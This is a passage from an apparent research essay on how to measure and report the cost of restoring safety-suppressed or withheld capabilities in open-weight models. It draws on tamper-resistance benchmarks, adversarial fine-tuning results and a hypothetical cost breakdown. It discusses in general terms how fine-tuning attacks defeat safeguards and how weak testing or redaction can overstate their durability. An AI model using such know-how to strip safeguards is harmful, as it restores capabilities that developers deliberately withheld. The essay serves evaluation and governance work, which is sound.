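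All 21 models in the main comparison, including five with added defenses, scored above 0.74 on their worst attack. One defense, TAR, lowered the worst-attack score by 0.12. But before any attack, the model with TAR scored only about 0.18 on the knowledge test, compared with 0.45 without it, so TAR's apparent durability may partly reflect the damage it did to the model.

Another comparison shows that results depend heavily on the strength of the test. Hossain and colleagues tuned a defense called Booster against a weak attack, with at most 64 steps and 2% harmful examples. After this attack, Qwen3-8B had a harmfulness score of 0.56 without Booster and 0.07 with it. After a full-strength attack, every defended model in the comparison scored at least 0.82. A developer who had run only the weak test could have reported in good faith that the defense was excellent.

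The search also adds to the cost. Forty trials of each of eight attacks on 21 models comes to 6,720 fine-tuning runs. Hossain and colleagues don't give the total computing time, but their settings limit how much one search can use. The longest possible trial has 1,024 steps of 16 examples, each with at most 2,048 tokens. For a model with 8 billion parameters, that trial would take about 1.6 exaFLOPs and cost roughly $5, and 40 such trials would cost about $210.

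Training probably cost much less, since most trials were shorter and few examples are that long. But the $210 doesn't include the round of testing in each trial, which uses 560 knowledge questions and a set of harmful requests.

A tester who runs forty trials may still miss a better attack. When Hossain and colleagues ran a larger search on one model, adding two more optimizers did not help, but increasing the number of harmful examples from 64 to 3,000 raised the best score from about 0.63 to about 0.7. Searching over settings can't find an improvement that depends on data the tester didn't supply.

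### What tuning adds and what it hides

If testers tune the attack too little, restoring the capability appears to take more compute, data or expertise than it does. Developers who test their own safeguards have little reason to tune the attack well, and few publish such tests. Casper and colleagues know of only one frontier open-weight model, gpt-oss, whose developer reported adversarial fine-tuning before release.

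Heavy tuning can make the published figure too low. Suppose ordinary settings restore a capability for $80, and a tester then tries 40 others at up to $80 each and finds one that restores it for $10. Publishing $80 would overstate the cost for anyone who copies the better settings, but publishing $10 would leave out both the search, which cost up to $3,200, and the skill needed to know which settings were worth trying.

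In this example, though, someone who wants the capability once would pay the $80 rather than run the search. The cheaper settings save $70 per restoration, so the search recovers its cost only after about 46 restorations. The $80 is therefore a fair estimate of the compute cost of a first restoration, and the $10 is the cost of repeating it for people who already know the settings.

The choice is harder when ordinary settings don't work. At some of the learning rates in the *DETER* experiments, the model never reached parity within the run, and a tester who had tried only one of those rates would have reported that the safeguard held. The first person to restore the capability then has to search for settings that work. Each trial in those experiments could use up to 4.1 million tokens, about twice the 2.09 million reported for the largest suppressed model.

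Rescaling is an extreme case because it adds almost no compute. The method Rosati and colleagues used takes a single pass over part of the model, but devising it required an understanding of how the shape of a network affects training. A GPU-hour figure for a restoration that used this method would be accurate but would not measure that expertise.

Shared tools make this kind of skill easier to copy. Anyone can start a TamperBench search with one command, and the software already includes its developers' judgment about which settings to vary and how far. The cost a later user reports will not include the hours the developers spent building it.

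## What a restoration cost report should contain

Conferences and AI developers have rules about reporting resources, but they wrote few of them with restoration in mind.

### What conferences ask for

NeurIPS (2026), one of the largest machine-learning conferences, rejects any paper submitted without a completed checklist. Under the item on compute, authors should state the type of processor, the compute for each run and an estimated total. They should also disclose whether the whole project used more compute than the reported experiments, for example because of preliminary or failed runs.

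NeurIPS doesn't ask how much more compute was used, so authors could give the same answer whether failed runs doubled the total or multiplied it by a hundred. They can also answer "No" to the whole item if they justify it, which is generally not grounds for rejection.

The answers vary accordingly. *The World Is Bigger! A Computationally-Embedded Perspective on the Big World Hypothesis* (2025) answers "No" because the local cluster had not logged its use. It adds that a modern GPU could repeat the experiments in less than 24 hours, which helps someone repeating the work but doesn't show how much compute the original project used. *An Analytical Model of Compute-limited Multistage Training Pipelines* (2026) answers "Yes" and refers to an appendix on the experiments that "required considerable compute". A restoration might have no experiments that need considerable compute, since Anole's final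 run took only 4 GPU-hours.

ACL Rolling Review's *Responsible NLP Research checklist*, which many language-processing conferences use, is stricter. Authors should give a compute budget for all experiments, "not just the final runs". They can give an estimate if they have no exact record. They should also report the results of searches for good settings, even if they stopped a search early.

The most useful rule for restorations may be an older one from NAACL's *Reproducibility Checklist* (2021), which required papers to report the exact number of training and evaluation runs for any result that involved several experiments. With that number and the scores, a reader could estimate how often an attempt succeeds.

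Both current checklists cover payments to annotators and other research participants. Neither asks how many hours the researchers themselves worked.

Kang and colleagues are more open than most, since they report 71 hours of training and state that this excludes exploratory runs. But they spent those hours building a safeguard, which makes an image model produce bad edits of pictures that their owners have marked as protected. For removing the safeguard, the paper reports the number of passes through the attacker's training images, which is one for the ordinary version and more than 20 for a hardened version.

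Their other figures allow a rough conversion to time. Training the ordinary safeguard took about 35 hours for 80 passes through 3,602 images, or 0.44 seconds per image. The attack used 73 images, so at the same speed one pass would take about half a minute and 20 passes about 11 minutes. Kang and colleagues call the extra resistance a delay on a single consumer GPU and "not security". A reader who saw only that the hardened safeguard lasted more than 20 times as long could easily mistake that delay for security.

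### What developers report

Developers usually publish a model card, a document that describes a model and how they tested it. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (2026) argues that these cards focus on performance at the expense of safety. The paper proposes adding a "safety card" that covers which models a release descends from, how its developer aligned it, and its safety test results. A restoration cost would fit well among those results.

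Casper and colleagues note that model cards often omit how much data the developer filtered out and how much compute the filtering took. They also list several alternative measures of an attack's size, including tokens, steps, compute and effort. Two developers could therefore report restoration costs using different measures, and readers would be unable to compare the results.

The gpt-oss model card covers this subject in more detail than most, but in it OpenAI describes its simulated adversary's compute budget only as large. In response to outside reviewers' comments on an early draft of the companion paper by Wallace and colleagues, OpenAI clarified its assumptions about the cost of adversarial fine-tuning and about attackers with few resources.

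Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, revised in April 2026, includes more specific commitments. Meta says it will publish a preparedness report with each frontier model release, describing how testers drew out the model's abilities and the "time and resources spent". Before releasing a model's weights, Meta will also train the model in the relevant dangerous subjects to estimate how capable it could become.

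A report that met both commitments could come close to giving a restoration cost, at least for abilities that safety training had suppressed. But Meta doesn't promise to calculate one. It says it "may take into account monetary costs" and other barriers, such as access to compute, restricted materials or laboratories. The framework also covers only catastrophic risks, so a withheld image generator like Chameleon's would probably fall outside it.

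### A report form

A restorer could record nearly everything that matters in ten entries. The last column of the table gives the entries for Anole, based on what its developers published.

| Entry | What to record | Anole |
|---|---|---|
| Withheld capability | The missing part or ability, and how the developer withheld it | Image output, with the image part of the output layer disabled |
| Recovery threshold | The test, the target score and the reason for choosing it | None, only sample pictures |
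| Final run | Processor type, hours and operation count | 8 A100s for 30 minutes |
| Earlier runs | Number of runs and total compute, including crashes | At least one failed run, compute unknown |
| Data | Number of examples, source, price and hours of preparation | 5,859 images, preparation time unknown |
| Skilled work | Hours at each level of experience, and fees for AI agents | Unknown |
| Prior assets | Borrowed code, models, data and advice, and who else can get them | Meta's code and a proposed change to a public library |
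| Elapsed time | Dates of the start and of the first success | At most about three weeks, judging by release dates |
| Abandoned approaches | What the team tried, and what it spent before stopping | Fine-tuning all the parameters with the same settings |
| Ranges | A low and a high estimate for anything the team didn't log | None |

A team that kept a log from the start could fill in most of these entries in a few minutes each. The Anole group could probably have filled in every row.

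Restorers should list the assets they already had without pricing them. A free software library, for example, serves thousands of users, and no one can say how much of its developers' time to count toward one restoration. The reader mainly needs to know whether each asset is public, for sale or private.

Public assets can also change quickly. Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026) announced the weights of a model with 816 billion parameters on 15 October. On the same day, PyTorch's *Muse Spark 1.2 Is Now Open Weights* (2026) described software support for fine-tuning it and for reinforcement learning. Jack Morris had to write some of his own tools when he tried to recover the base version of gpt-oss-20b. If a restoration relied on the newer software, the report should name it, because the same work might have taken far longer a year earlier.

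A restoration cost report should list fees for AI agents alongside the skilled hours they replace. ACL Rolling Review asks authors whether they used AI assistants, and NeurIPS asks about language models only when they are an important, original or non-standard part of the core methods. Neither asks for the cost, so a team that replaced 100 hours of engineering with $2,000 of agent fees could leave out both figures.

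Elapsed time needs a separate entry because readers can't work it out from the hours of labor. A team could spread the same 120 hours over three weeks or over a year of weekends, and in the second case the capability would stay out of reach for much longer.

### A worked example

The figures in this example are hypothetical. A small team rebuilds the missing encoder of an open-weight speech model and reaches a threshold it set in advance.

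| Entry | Quantity | Unit price | Cost | Share of total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Final run | 20 GPU-hours | $4 | $80 | 0.5% |
| Earlier runs | 300 GPU-hours | $4 | $1,200 | 7.4% |
| Paired data | 1,000 pairs | $3 | $3,000 | 18.4% |
| Skilled work | 120 hours | $100 | $12,000 | 73.7% |
| Total | | | $16,280 | 100% |

If the team reported only the final run, the published cost would be $80, about 0.5% of what it spent. If it followed ACL Rolling Review's rule and counted the compute for every experiment, the figure would be $1,280, which still leaves out 92% of the cost.

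Later restorers would need much less time. Suppose that following a published recipe takes eight hours of skilled work, including checking the result, and that installing the restored weights takes half an hour.

| Entry | First restorer | With the recipe | With the recipe and the data | With the restored weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compute | $1,280 | $80 | $80 | $0 |
| Paired data | $3,000 | $3,000 | $0 | $0 |
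| Skilled work | $12,000 | $800 | $800 | $50 |
| Total | $16,280 | $3,880 | $880 | $50 |

Even someone who has the recipe and the data spends 11 times the price of the final run. The $80 figure would be right only for someone who had both and counted their own time as free, as a hobbyist might.

The recipe saves the second restorer $12,400, and the data saves another $3,000. If the pairs had cost $30 each, the data would have saved $30,000, more than the recipe.

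### Which input dominates

The prices in the example are guesses, so it helps to see how the result changes with them. If w is the hourly wage and p is the price of a pair, the first restorer's total in dollars is

$$T = 1{,}280 + 1{,}000\,p + 120\,w$$

The table gives this total for several prices, with the largest input and its share in brackets.

| Hourly wage | Pairs free | Pairs at $3 | Pairs at $30 |
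|---|---|---|---|
| $25 | $4,280 (labor, 70%) | $7,280 (labor and data, 41% each) | $34,280 (data, 88%) |
| $100 | $13,280 (labor, 90%) | $16,280 (labor, 74%) | $43,280 (data, 69%) |
| $200 | $25,280 (labor, 95%) | $28,280 (labor, 85%) | $55,280 (data, 54%) |

Labor costs more than data whenever a pair costs less than 12% of the hourly wage, or $12 at $100 an hour.

Compute is never the largest input in the table. It would be the largest only if the wage fell below about $10.70 an hour and the price of a pair fell below $1.28. Doubling the GPU rental price would raise the original total by only about 8%. These results depend on the hypothetical quantities and would be very different for a restoration that needed 30,000 GPU-hours.

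A team can use the same arithmetic to decide what to measure more carefully. Suppose it kept no log and can say only that the earlier runs took between 200 and 500 GPU-hours and the skilled work between 80 and 200 hours. The total would then be between $11,880 and $25,080. Uncertainty about the hours of skilled work accounts for $12,000 of that $13,200 range, so a timesheet would narrow the range far more than an exact record of the compute.

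### One total or separate quantities

A single dollar total has advantages. Inputs can partly replace one another, so comparing one input at a time can mislead. A team that generated its pairs on rented processors would seem to waste compute next to a team that bought its pairs, even if it spent less overall. Reporting a total also requires the team to put a value on its own time, which restorers otherwise tend to leave out.

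But a total depends on the restorer as well as the model. In the example, a team that earned $25 an hour would spend $7,280 instead of $16,280 for the same work. Prices also change, so a total from 2024 can't be compared with one from 2026 unless the reader knows the quantities behind them.

Equal totals can also hide different obstacles. A restoration that required only compute, 4,070 GPU-hours of it, would also cost $16,280. Better AI agents might soon make the first restoration much cheaper, because most of its cost is skilled work, but they would do little to reduce the cost of the compute-only one.

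The total is least useful when an input isn't for sale. If the team had received its 1,000 pairs for free and nobody else could get them, its total would be $13,280, but a team without the pairs couldn't use that figure to estimate its own cost.

Restorers should publish the quantity of each input first, with its price and the date, and then the total. A developer in another country can use the quantities to recalculate the total with local wages, but can't recover them from the total alone. If money can't buy an input, restorers should say so instead of entering a price.

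### When a cost report could help misuse

A full report could help someone restore a dangerous capability. The list of abandoned approaches is especially concerning because it can spare the next restorer most of the search. In the example, if one sentence naming the part that needed repair would have saved half of the earlier runs and 60 hours of work, that sentence would save the next team $6,600.

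Publishing the numbers also carries some risk. An attacker who learns that a restoration took 20 GPU-hours and three weeks knows that it is possible and roughly how much compute and time it takes. A low total might encourage people who would otherwise never have tried.

But developers need these figures to decide what to release, and keeping them secret may not stop others from restoring the capability. Kang and colleagues point out that their attack reruns the provider's own training procedure with a different target, so it needs nothing that an infringer lacks. They also argue that someone who relies on an overstated guarantee is worse off than someone who knows the protection is fragile. Casper and colleagues argue more broadly for openness about methods and evaluations, which they consider essential to a rigorous science of managing these risks.

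Both arguments are stronger for some capabilities than for others. An artist who learns that a safeguard is weak can stop relying on it and keep their pictures offline. The public can't take a similar precaution against a model that has regained knowledge of biological weapons, and the developer can't recall the weights. In that case a detailed warning may help attackers more than it helps anyone else.

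One compromise is to publish the costs and keep the methods private. OpenAI did part of this with gpt-oss. It described its adversarial fine-tuning in general terms, did not release the resulting models, and shared non-public details of the data and methods with METR, SecureBio and the researcher Daniel Kang. Meta says it will redact some information from its preparedness reports and explain the redactions as far as it can without creating undue risk.

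Under this compromise, however, outsiders can't check the figure. A developer that wants to release a model has a reason to report a high restoration cost, and it could do so by running a weak attack and redacting the details. Casper and colleagues warn that the lack of common tests already gives developers an incentive to game their evaluations with superficial safeguards.

Outside reviewers can reduce this problem if they have enough access and the developer listens to them. OpenAI's reviewers made 22 recommendations, and the company acted on 11, including 9 of the 12 that the reviewers marked as highly urgent. It added new data and a new test as a result. Reviewers checking a restoration cost would also need the logs of every run, since a developer can easily leave failed attempts out of a written summary.

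For a capability such as image output, the case for publishing the whole form is strong, because the possible harm is limited and other open models can already generate pictures. For hazardous biology, a restorer could publish the threshold, rounded quantities and the number of approaches tried, and show the approaches themselves only to reviewers. Voice cloning is harder to decide. A working method lets people impersonate others, but many open models can already clone voices, so keeping one more method secret would probably prevent little fraud.
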